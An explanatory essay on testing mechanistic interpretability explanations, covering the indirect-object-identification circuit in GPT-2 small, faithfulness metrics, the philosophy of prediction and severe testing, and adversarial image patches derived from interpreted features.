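# Testing mechanistic explanations by predicting model behaviour on novel and adversarial inputs

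## Mechanistic explanations and the predictions they make

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. Developers design the training process, but they don't write the procedures the network learns from it. A mechanistic explanation is an account of which internal components produce a particular behaviour and what each of them computes.

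In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding how a network reaches its decisions as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve another practical goal. They judge a proposed explanation by whether it makes good predictions about the network, and they complain that researchers have often mistaken hypotheses for conclusions.

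### From tokens to probabilities

Most of the explanations discussed here concern transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to the vector at each position. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Attention sublayers move information between positions, while feed-forward sublayers (or MLPs) transform the information at a single position. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the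 vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

An attention sublayer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes a "query" vector and compares it with the "key" vectors at that position and every earlier one. Positions with better matches get more weight. The head then adds a weighted mix of the "value" vectors from those positions to the residual stream. Where a head reads from is separable from what it copies, so an explanation has to cover both. Much of this research relies on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Its small size by current standards is a large part of why researchers could analyse its mechanisms.

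A feature is a direction or unit in the network's activity that represents one property of the input. In an example from Rai and colleagues, the token "dog" might activate features for "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". A circuit is the subset of components and connections that carries out a task. One of the smallest known circuits has two heads and continues repeated text. Suppose a passage contains "Mr Dursley", with the name split into "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "Mr D". At the first "urs", one head has recorded that the preceding token was "D". A later head, active at the new "D", matches that record and raises the logit of "urs". These two heads are the circuit. An explanation also describes what each head does, and that description can be wrong even when the heads are correctly identified.

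### The name task

The best-studied circuit in a language model belongs to a task known as indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated prompts of this form from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They proposed that the model carries out a three-step algorithm:

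1. Find all the names in the sentence (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They attributed these steps to 26 attention heads in seven classes. The "S" in some of the labels stands for the subject, here John.

| Head type | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | The word after the first "John" | Record there that "John" came just before |
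| Duplicate Token Heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write down its position, which signals a repeat |
| Induction Heads | The second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and deliver the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition Heads | The final word, "to" | Read the repeat signal and steer the Name Mover Heads away from "John" |
| Name Mover Heads | The final word | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
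| Negative Name Mover Heads | The final word | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | The final word | Take over the copying when an experimenter disables the Name Mover Heads |

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find backup heads. When they disabled all the Name Mover Heads at once, the margin between the two names shrank by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

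The head-level account is more detailed than the three steps. For instance, the S-Inhibition Heads pass on two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and the position has the larger effect. This cannot be inferred from "remove every name that occurs more than once". The account is also incomplete, because Wang and colleagues did not analyse the feed-forward sublayers. The model can no longer do the task when all the feed-forward sublayers after the first layer are disabled.

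### Switching off the rest of the network

To find out what a circuit does by itself, experimenters ablate the rest of the model by replacing its activations with other values. The result depends on which values they choose.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the usual output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and chose mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. Their reference prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The average keeps only what these prompts have in common, so a head that normally outputs "Mary" still signals that a name belongs here, but not which one. However, the average can be a state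 the network never enters. Rai and colleagues give the example of activity that always lies on a circle, whose mean is at the empty centre. Resample ablation avoids this by copying in the component's value from one other prompt, the donor, but it also brings in details specific to that prompt.

The choice of ablation value affects what an explanation claims. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that the ablation partly defines the task. In the name task, for example, under zero ablation the circuit itself has to work out that a name should come next, whereas under mean ablation the averages supply that information. Ablating the heads outside a circuit also alters the inputs to the heads inside it, because the inside heads read what the outside heads write, and no choice of value entirely prevents this. Geng, Zhang and colleagues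 (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this context distortion. Because of it, a circuit in isolation is never quite the same as the circuit at work in the intact model.

### Scoring the match

Suppose that on the John-and-Mary prompt the full model gives "Mary" a logit of 16 and "John" a logit of 12.5. The logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one, is 3.5. With everything outside the circuit ablated, suppose the logits are 14 and 11, a difference of 3.0. The faithfulness ratio is the circuit's difference over the model's:

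faithfulness = 3.0 / 3.5 ≈ 0.86

The ideal ratio is 1. A ratio of 2 means that the circuit fails to reproduce the model's behaviour because it separates the names twice as sharply. A negative ratio means that the circuit and the model rank the names in opposite orders.

Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in the full model. The real circuit fell short of that by 0.46, so it reached 87% of the full model's value. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) repeated the measurement on 200 prompts of their own and got 3.119 for the circuit and 3.484 for the full model, or 89.5%.

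Some researchers first subtract a baseline from both numbers. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses the score of an empty circuit, one with every component ablated. If the empty circuit in the invented example still gave "Mary" a lead of 0.5, the ratio would be (3.0 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5), or 0.83. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) subtracts the model's score on a corrupted version of the prompt. Because baselines differ, ratios from different papers are not always comparable, even for the same circuit.

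Averaging can also hide a circuit's errors on individual prompts. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 6 and 1 and the circuit's are 4 and 3, both average 3.5, so the ratio of averages is a perfect 1 even though the circuit is well off on each prompt. Averaging the two ratios gives 1.83. Miller and colleagues found the same discrepancy in practice. The name circuit matches GPT-2 small on average but misses it on many single prompts, and averaging prompt by prompt gives substantially higher percentages than the method Wang and colleagues used.

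Researchers favour logit difference over probability because most effects add up roughly linearly in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate changes near a threshold and flatten them elsewhere (*How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024). Increasing the logit difference from 0 to 1 lifts Mary's share of the two names' probability from 50% to 73%, while increasing it from 4 to 5 lifts her share only from 98.2% to 99.3%. Taking a difference also cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally.

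That cancellation creates a blind spot, which KL divergence covers. It compares the two probability distributions over the whole vocabulary:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) )

Here p(t) is the model's probability for token t, q(t) is the circuit's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If "Mary" and "John" were the only tokens in the example, the model would assign them 97.1% and 2.9% and the circuit 95.3% and 4.7%, giving a divergence of about 0.004 (with natural logarithms). If the circuit then moved half of its probability to the word "the" and kept the two names in the same proportion, the logit difference would still be 3.0 and faithfulness still 0.86, but the divergence would rise to about 0.70.

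### Two ways an explanation can predict

When a paper reports that an explanation predicts a model's behaviour on new inputs, it may mean either of two quite different procedures.

One way to get a prediction from a mechanistic explanation is to run the circuit. The experimenter feeds the new input to the network, ablates everything outside the circuit, and compares the output with that of the intact model. This gives a full probability distribution for any text, and it doesn't require understanding how the circuit works. Geng and colleagues did this with the published name circuit on 100 unseen prompts, using resample ablation, and the circuit's answer agreed with the model's 99% of the time. Such agreement is evidence that the chosen components are enough to produce the answer under that ablation, but it doesn't show whether the explanation of what they do is true.

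The other procedure is to reason from the algorithm. Someone reads the new sentence, applies the three steps by hand or in a few lines of code, and writes down a name before anyone runs the model. This requires no access to the network's weights and tests the human-readable claim itself. However, the prediction is only a name, with no probability attached, and the algorithm gives no prediction for some inputs.

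The isolated circuit and the algorithm it is said to implement can give different predictions for the same prompt. If the remark "Mary was happy" is added to the John-and-Mary prompt just before John hands over the drink, both names repeat, so step two of the algorithm removes both and leaves no name to output. Someone reasoning only from the algorithm would therefore expect the model to have no way to choose between the names. Yet when Nainani and colleagues ran the isolated circuit on prompts like this, it favoured "Mary", and by a wider margin than the full model did. Someone who ran only the circuit would have concluded that the explanation covers such prompts. Both would have been wrong about GPT-2 small, which still usually ranks "Mary" first but by a smaller margin than it does without the added remark.

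### Three kinds of test input

How much a correct prediction is worth also depends on where the input came from. Fresh samples are new draws from the same generator that supplied the original prompts. Shifted inputs pose the same task but differ systematically from those prompts, in wording, in the order of the names or in language. Inputs built from the explanation are ones that a researcher designs by asking where the described mechanism ought to break. With the name task, the combinations look like this:

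| Test input | Running the circuit | Reasoning from the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample: "When Paul and Laura went to the park, Paul gave a book to" | Keep the 26 heads, ablate the rest, and compare answer and logit difference with the intact model | Predict "Laura" and count how often the model ranks Laura above Paul |
| Shifted input: "Laura met Paul at the park, and before leaving Paul handed a book to" | Make the same comparison, after deciding which prompts supply the replacement values | Predict "Laura", because the three steps do not depend on wording |
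| Built from the explanation: "When Paul and Laura went to the park, Laura was happy. Paul gave a book to" | Check whether the circuit's logit difference falls as far as the model's does | Predict no clear winner and check whether the model's logit difference falls towards zero |

Fresh samples guard against a circuit that fits only the prompts used to find it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) sensibly selects its sets of heads on one draw of prompts, tests them on another, and compares them with random sets of the same size from the same layers. Even then, some predictions can succeed without any knowledge of the model's insides. GPT-2 small gets the name task right more than 99% of the time, so anyone can forecast its behaviour very well by always predicting the correct answer. The few mistakes are the informative cases. When Zhang and colleagues ran the name circuit under mean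 ablation, it agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model answered correctly and on 15.2% of those it got wrong, with a faithfulness ratio of 0.956. On ordinary prompts, the three-step algorithm always yields the right name, so it can't predict any of the model's errors.

Shifted inputs are a harder test of an explanation, and using them requires decisions that the original description may not settle. Wang and colleagues defined their circuit by heads at particular positions, such as "the word after the first mention of the subject". When a sentence is rearranged, researchers have to decide which words now play those roles. In the sentence where Laura appears twice, the second "Laura" has no role in the original circuit, so a strict test ablates the connections that lead from it.

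Inputs built from the explanation also need a control, because an extra sentence makes the prompt longer and odder, which might hurt the model for reasons unrelated to repeated names. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote matching prompts in which the extra sentence mentions the subject again ("Paul was happy") instead of the other name. The algorithm still yields "Laura" for these prompts. They found that the logit difference dropped only when "Laura" was repeated, which counts in the explanation's favour.

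### One prompt or a class of prompts

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish older interpretability research on why a model made one particular decision from mechanistic research on how a model solves a general class of problems. An explanation of a model's behaviour on a single prompt might be that head 9.9 (a Name Mover Head in layer 9) attended to "Mary" and copied it to the output. An experimenter can test that claim by removing the head's contribution and measuring how the logits change on the same sentence. The claim implies nothing about other sentences unless someone specifies which ones it covers. An input-general explanation already specifies the class of inputs it covers, so a failure on any member of that class counts against it.

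How wide the class can be is an empirical question, and recent work suggests that it may be narrower than a task's name implies. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt in the name task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clean clusters according to which name came first. Head 9.9 moves the right name to the output in both clusters, but it uses different cues. When the indirect object is the later name, earlier heads tag it with a signal that was automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When it is the earlier name, that cue does not help, and the head receives more general signals about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, another small language model, the clusters followed the wording of the template instead. A language model produced the labels, and Franco and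 colleagues call them suggestive, but the clusters do not depend on them. One three-step algorithm may therefore be summarising two mechanisms. The clusters also make the distinction between fresh and shifted inputs less clear, because a generator that mixes both name orders is already sampling from two different cases.

Wu and colleagues found a sharper split in subject–verb agreement, the task of following "The book on the table" with a singular verb, for example. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group shared almost no connections with those for the other. Because nobody can list every possible template, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a comprehensive circuit for a whole task.

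That may be too pessimistic, because two circuits can share few connections and still predict each other's behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) took circuits found on words of one frequency, tested them on words of another, and measured transfer between 0.81 and 0.99. In a control with models trained to follow two different rules depending on a cue, transfer stayed near 1 within a rule and fell across rules, so the test can detect a change of mechanism. However, changing how common the words are is a milder shift than changing the sentence around them, so high transfer across word frequencies does not establish high transfer across sentences.

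## Why a successful prediction counts as evidence

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small handles the name task, then proposed a circuit to explain what they saw. The circuit was bound to fit those prompts, because they would have proposed a different one if it hadn't. A correct prediction about a prompt nobody has run seems to be better evidence. Philosophers have argued since the 1840s about whether it is, and their answers affect how much a successful attack on a model shows about the explanation it was based on.

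### Prediction and accommodation

A theory accommodates an observation that its author used to build it, and predicts one that its author did not use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held that a theory could not get a surprising result right by chance, while John Stuart Mill thought such successes impressed only "the ignorant vulgar". In the twentieth century, Karl Popper argued that a confirmation counts only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people unaware of the theory would have expected to fail, but he denied that passing such tests makes a theory probable.

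*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) uses a thought experiment to show why prediction seems to matter. One person watches 99 coin tosses that follow no obvious pattern, lists the results, and predicts that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another person predicts all hundred tosses beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Both give the same list, but the second person's forecast of heads deserves far more trust. The first person listed the 99 results after seeing them, so the list would have matched however the coin landed. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)^99, or less than one in 10^29, so the second person almost certainly has some reliable method.

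John Maynard Keynes thought it was irrelevant whether a hypothesis came before or after the data. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other reasons for it, and that those reasons provide the extra support. Colin Howson added an example in which data support a conclusion drawn directly from them. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, finds that 30% are black, and concludes that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. Both points seem right to me as objections to a rule that the hypothesis must come before the data. A prompt that someone ran years ago can still be a fair test of a circuit, provided that nobody used it to find the circuit.

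Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a poor method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means matching the accidents of a data set along with its real pattern. One standard guard, the Akaike criterion, scores a model by its fit minus a penalty for flexibility:

score = log-likelihood of the data − number of adjustable parameters

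Suppose a model with 3 parameters reaches a log-likelihood of −40 and a model with 10 reaches −36. The second fits better, but subtracting the number of parameters from each log-likelihood gives scores of −43 and −46, so the first should predict new data better. A record of successful prediction is evidence that the theorist did not overfit, but it adds nothing if everyone can see both models and compute these scores.

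Circuits mostly fall under the second case. There are more than 10^28 ways to choose 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, and researchers also choose the ablation, the score and the words that describe each head. Researchers have no agreed way to count these choices and correct for them, so the practical substitute is to test the circuit on data that played no part in them.

Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that data are more likely to have been manipulated or fabricated when a theorist predicted them than when the theorist accommodated them, that is, fitted the theory to data already known. In interpretability, fabrication is easy to catch when the model is public, since anyone can rerun the prompt. Selective reporting is harder to catch, and a researcher who has announced that an attack will work has a reason to keep trying variants until one does,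 then report only that one.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo emphasises the test rather than the order of events. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she counts a claim as severely tested to the extent that it has passed a test that probably would have found its flaws, if it had any. When a method was practically guaranteed to produce agreement, she calls the result "bad evidence, no test".

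This standard explains why some accommodation is harmless. If a teacher reports a class's average exam score, that claim comes entirely from the data, but a false average could hardly have fitted the scores. The standard also explains how a held-out test can be worthless. In clinical trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010, researchers claimed to predict which chemotherapy would suit a patient. A whistleblower reported that, in validation, they had kept only the samples that best fitted their model, removing over half of the originals. When outside statisticians kept training and test data separate, the predictions did no better than chance. An interpretability researcher who drops "unsuitable" prompts after seeing the model's answers makes the same mistake.

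A severe test also has to probe the right claim. In *Response to Ben Recht's post ("What is Statistics' Purpose?")* (2024), Mayo points out that ruling out chance as the cause of an effect does not by itself support a theory that explains it. If inserting a sentence lowers GPT-2's logit difference on 500 prompts far too consistently to be chance, the sentence has a real effect, but that alone doesn't show that a repeated name is the cause.

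### What makes an explanation risky

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply this philosophy to neural networks in *Evaluating Explanations*. They hold that any mechanistic explanation must be falsifiable, and they distinguish two kinds of empirical success. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation assigns to the data available when it was proposed, and fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to data that was not yet available. Fruitfulness covers both new data from the same source and data that people collect only because the explanation suggested where it might fail, such as attacks built from a circuit.

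An explanation's precision can be defined as the log-probability it would assign, on average, to the data if it were true. An explanation that concentrates its probability on a few outcomes scores higher than one that spreads it widely. For example, "An extra mention of Mary will remove most of her lead over John, and an extra mention of John will not" is more precise than "An extra mention of Mary will affect the answer", because it is compatible with far fewer results.

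They also ask whether an explanation is hard to vary, meaning that no small edit would improve the balance

log(accuracy) − complexity

Revising an explanation involves the same trade-off between fit and complexity as the Akaike score. Suppose the three-step algorithm fails on prompts containing "Mary was happy", and its defender adds a fourth step that ignores any name followed by "was happy". The patched algorithm fits those prompts, but it is more complicated, and the patch doesn't cover "Mary felt tired". If the defender instead finds that the model discounts names in any sentence that doesn't describe the transfer of an object, the revision predicts behaviour on other prompts, which someone can check.

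### Many explanations for one behaviour

Several explanations may fit the same data well, even when the data are sound. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could, in principle, determine its value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in this sense. They used networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

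They first ran each possible circuit alone, with everything else removed, and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, from algorithm to network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". They searched the network for places where it might compute the intermediate steps of each algorithm. They scored each candidate by interchange intervention accuracy, which measures how often swapping an internal variable between two inputs changes the output as the algorithm implies. They found 159 candidates with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm. So even a test that intervenes on the network's internals did not single out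 one algorithm.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first method. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

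These counts treat the same algorithm placed in different units as separate explanations, a distinction that matters for editing the network but less for forecasting its output. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so testing on them rules out very few explanations. Language offers vastly more inputs, but that helps only if researchers test on those for which the candidate explanations predict different outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also cite a conflict outside these experiments, in which two published analyses of the same algorithmic task proposed mutually inconsistent mechanisms, each apparently valid.

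Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation needn't be unique as long as it predicts well. This is reasonable for inputs on which all the surviving explanations agree. Where they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the original data aren't enough to tell which.

New inputs do not always distinguish between explanations that fit the original inputs equally well. In a 2026 experiment on a similar XOR network, two subcircuits both answered the four basic inputs correctly. The experimenters then tested them with added noise and with inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1), and neither subcircuit did clearly better. Changing the activity of units inside the network favoured one of them, but only by a modest margin. In a second network, trained with almost no noise, one subcircuit did better under noise and another did better on inputs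 outside the training range.

A strange input helps us choose between explanations only if they imply different outputs for it, so I think it is better to look for such inputs than to make prompts odd in general. If two explanations imply the same output for every input, no behavioural test, however adversarial, can distinguish them, and only evidence from inside the network could.

### From tested prompts to a general claim

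Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this situation in terms of causal inference. Hypotheses that cannot be distinguished using the available evidence form an equivalence class, and the evidence supports only what they have in common. The paper's example is a pair of iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

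Researchers in causal inference distinguish claims about association, about intervention and about counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case). Take a language model's refusal of harmful requests. If activity in one layer correlates with refusal, a researcher can conclude that refusal is readable from that layer. If replacing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can conclude that the intervention works under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the model has no other refusal mechanism, or that this one will operate on a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusal. To conclude that it will, the researcher needs a reason to think that the relevant causal relations stay the same on the new prompts. The theory of transportability in causal inference covers when such transfer is justified.

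Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The figure depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so it is better evidence of ambiguous language than of false findings.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, by Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes a component's causal relevance from its causal role. If disabling a component changes the model's behaviour, that shows the component is relevant. But several accounts of what it does may fit that result, partly because other components can compensate for the loss. To test a proposed role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation the component supposedly performs, then deriving what a given disturbance should change and what it should leave the same.

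### How much a successful attack is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to put numbers on this. The odds that an explanation is true, after a test, are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(attack succeeds, if the explanation is true) / P(attack succeeds, if it is false)

Suppose an attack would succeed with probability 0.9 if the explanation is true. If the model is so brittle that the attack would succeed with probability 0.3 even if the explanation is false, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, and someone who started at even odds should move to 75% confidence in the explanation. If the second probability is only 0.02, the ratio is 45, and the same person should move to about 98%. The evidence is stronger in the second case only because the same success would have been more surprising if the explanation were false. In Mayo's terms, the test had a 70%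 chance of exposing a false explanation in the first case and a 98% chance in the second.

Selective reporting can sharply reduce a likelihood ratio of 45. Suppose a researcher tries twenty attacks and reports only the one that worked. If each attack had an independent 0.02 chance of succeeding under a false explanation, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 0.33. Under a true explanation at least one success is nearly certain, so the ratio falls to about 3.

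A successful prediction is also weaker evidence if a rival explanation predicts the same result. The probability of success given that the explanation is false is an average over all the ways it could be false, weighted by their probabilities. If a rival mechanism that also makes success 90% likely accounts for a tenth of the probability that the explanation is false, and success is 2% likely under the other alternatives, the average is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.108.

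| Situation | Chance of success if true | Chance of success if false | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle model | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 75% |
| Surprising attack | 0.9 | 0.02 | 45 | 98% |
| Surprising attack, with one serious rival | 0.9 | 0.108 | 8.3 | 89% |
| Best of twenty surprising attacks | nearly 1 | 0.33 | 3 | 75% |

In the first two situations, a failed attack has likelihood ratios of 0.1 / 0.7 and 0.1 / 0.98, which cut the odds that the explanation is correct by factors of 7 and about 10. A failed attack is therefore strong evidence against the explanation, even when a successful one would have been weak evidence for it. This holds only because the explanation implied a success rate of 0.9. If it had implied 0.4, a failure would be much weaker evidence.

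Some philosophers argue that a successful prediction supports only the parts of a theory used to derive it, since false theories such as Ptolemaic astronomy have also made impressive predictions. The same restriction seems sensible for circuits. Someone could derive the repeated-name attack from step two of the algorithm without knowing that attention heads exist. The attack's success would therefore support the claim that the model suppresses repeated names, but would add little support for the claim that 26 particular heads do so.

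### What to settle before running the test

The calculations above suggest four things that a researcher should write down in advance.

1. State the predicted output and the size of the effect. A forecast that the logit difference will fall below a quarter of its usual value is much less likely to come true by accident than a forecast that it will change.
2. Define the domain: which prompts the explanation covers, how many the test will use, and how the researcher will draw them. Every prompt then counts, including the ones that spoil the result.
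3. Choose a control input that differs from the attack only in the property that the explanation treats as important, as when Wang and colleagues repeated the subject's name instead of the other name. The explanation should imply little or no effect on the control.
4. Run a comparison with attacks found without the explanation, for example by inserting random sentences or by automated search, with the same number of attempts and the same limits on length.

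Comparing an attack with random insertions of the same length gives a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio's denominator, which is the probability that the attack would succeed if the explanation were false. If random insertions break 30% of prompts, an attack that breaks 35% is weak evidence for the explanation. The estimate can still be too low, because random insertions don't account for a rival mechanism that would have suggested the same attack. If there is a serious rival, the researcher should work out its predictions too and choose inputs for which the two sets of predictions differ.

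Writing all this down makes it easier for others to see how data were selected, but it does not remove every bias. Mayo warns that someone can still select or interpret data in favour of a hypothesis that was fixed in advance.

### Explanations with a limited domain

One good objection to using adversarial inputs at all is that an explanation may be true of a model's ordinary behaviour and imply nothing about bizarre prompts. The usual formula for a pendulum's period holds for small swings, and nobody rejects it because it fails for large ones. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise define an explanation as faithful only for a stated distribution of data, on which the intermediate steps it describes must closely match the model's activity. A strange prompt outside that distribution may trigger other mechanisms,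 and then a failed prediction does not show that the explanation of the ordinary ones was wrong.

I think the objection succeeds against anyone who treats every failed attack as a refutation. It is weaker when raised only after a prediction has failed. Physicists can say beforehand roughly where the pendulum formula stops being accurate. If a researcher sets a circuit's limits only after a prediction fails, and just tightly enough to exclude that failure, the new limit is ad hoc in Popper's sense, because it deals with one difficulty and has no other testable consequence.

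Excluding an unfavourable result is sometimes legitimate, though. During the 1919 eclipse, one set of photographs seemed to contradict Einstein's prediction about the bending of starlight. Astronomers discarded it on the grounds that the sun's heat had distorted a mirror. Mayo defends the decision because the claim about the mirror could itself be tested, although at least one historian doubts that the evidence was good enough.

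Interpretability researchers have an advantage over the astronomers because they can rerun the model and look inside it. Suppose the repeated-name attack fails. If the heads that normally detect repeats are inactive on the attacked prompts, that is independent evidence that the prompts lie outside the mechanism's range. If those heads respond as usual and pass on their signal but the answer doesn't change, the mechanism is operating, and the explanation of how it affects the output is wrong or incomplete.

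An explanation that covers only prompts like those already studied may be true, but it gives no grounds for confidence about prompts an attacker chooses, because the attacker can use other kinds of prompts. Extending the claim to every input in a larger set requires either a proof or further successful predictions on inputs from that set.

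## Adversarial images built from interpreted neurons and features

Researchers used explanations of image classifiers to build inputs before Wang and colleagues published the name circuit. An image classifier takes a photograph's pixels and computes a score for each label on a fixed list. Most of these experiments use ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as "grey whale", "wok" and "fly".

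An attacker with access to a classifier's weights can fool it without being able to explain how it works. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the score of a wrong label, then adjusts all the pixels together. The changes usually look like faint noise, so they reveal little about what the network has learned. Some researchers have attempted the harder task of describing what a part of the network detects, then using that description to choose an ordinary object or written word that should produce one particular wrong label.

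### From a description to a wrong label

A unit in a vision network, also called a neuron, outputs a number that rises when some pattern appears in the image. In many classifiers, the score of a class is a weighted sum of the activity in the last layer of units:

score(c) = b(c) + Σ w(c, i) · a(i)

Here a(i) is the activity of unit i, w(c, i) is the weight from that unit to class c, and b(c) is a constant. Getting from a unit to a prediction takes four steps:

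1. Describe the unit, by looking at the photographs that activate it most or by generating an image that maximises its activity (feature visualisation).
2. Read the weights from the unit to the classes, and find a class that the unit supports even though the described object doesn't belong to it.
3. Paste the object into a photograph of something else.
4. Predict that the label will change to the class the unit supports.

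Suppose a photograph of a grey whale scores 11 for "grey whale" and 9 for "great white shark". A unit that responds to red stitching has a weight of 0.9 to the shark class and 0.1 to the whale class. If pasting a baseball into the photograph raises the unit's activity by 3, the shark score rises by 2.7 to 11.7 and the whale score by 0.3 to 11.3, so the label changes to "great white shark".

This arithmetic leaves out the baseball's other effects. The baseball also hides part of the whale and activates other units, including some that support "baseball", so a correct description of one unit can still lead to a wrong prediction of the label. Units in earlier layers have no single weight linking them to the class score, so researchers approximate a unit's contribution by multiplying its activity by the rate at which the score changes with it.

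### The baseball and the shark

The baseball example is real, but the numbers above are invented. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, 2019) studied InceptionV1, a classifier that won the 2014 ImageNet competition. They ran a million images through it and recorded the activity of a whole layer at one random position in each. They arranged these records on a map with similar ones close together, divided the map into cells, and generated an icon for the average activity in each cell. They also estimated how much each cell supported each class. Their descriptions therefore apply to common combinations of units rather than single neurons.

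The researchers looked for possible mistakes by comparing the cells that supported one class with those that supported a similar one. Among the cells that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale", one cell's icon seemed to combine a shark's white teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching of a baseball. Adding a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the top label to "great white shark", and enlarging the baseball changed it to "baseball".

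They then tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the label to the intended one on about 2 in 5 images. The rate rose to about 1 in 2 with the best of the four corners and the most effective patch size, but choosing among these options gives the attack several chances to succeed. As a control, they pasted in patches of random noise, which hide as much of the original object without adding a new one.

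The noise control tests whether the patch works only by covering up the whale, but not whether the stitching matters. A plain white ball of the same size would be a better control for that, because the description implies it should have much less effect than a baseball.

In another of Carter and colleagues' examples, noodles pushed the classification from "frying pan" towards "wok", though less effectively than the baseball did its own. They suspect this happened because the training set contained more photographs of woks with noodles than of frying pans with noodles. Anyone familiar with the training set, or with cooking, could have made the same prediction without looking inside the network. The baseball result is more informative because baseballs and sharks rarely appear together, so someone who knew only which objects usually appear with which labels would not have predicted it.

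### Logical descriptions of single units

A short label often fits a unit badly. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for better descriptions by joining labels with AND, OR and NOT. They used a network trained to recognise scenes and examined the 512 units in its final convolutional layer. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activity was in the top 0.5%, then compared these regions with regions that people had labelled "water", "river", "blue" and so on. Their measure of agreement was intersection over union:

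IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region

If a unit is active on 100 pixels, a label covers 150 and they share 50, the intersection over union (IoU) is 50 / 200 = 0.25. One unit's best single-label description was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. With ten labels, its best description was a list of sports fields that excluded football fields, and the IoU rose to 0.17. Longer descriptions raised the average IoU across all units from 0.059 to 0.099, but most descriptions still matched the unit's active regions poorly.

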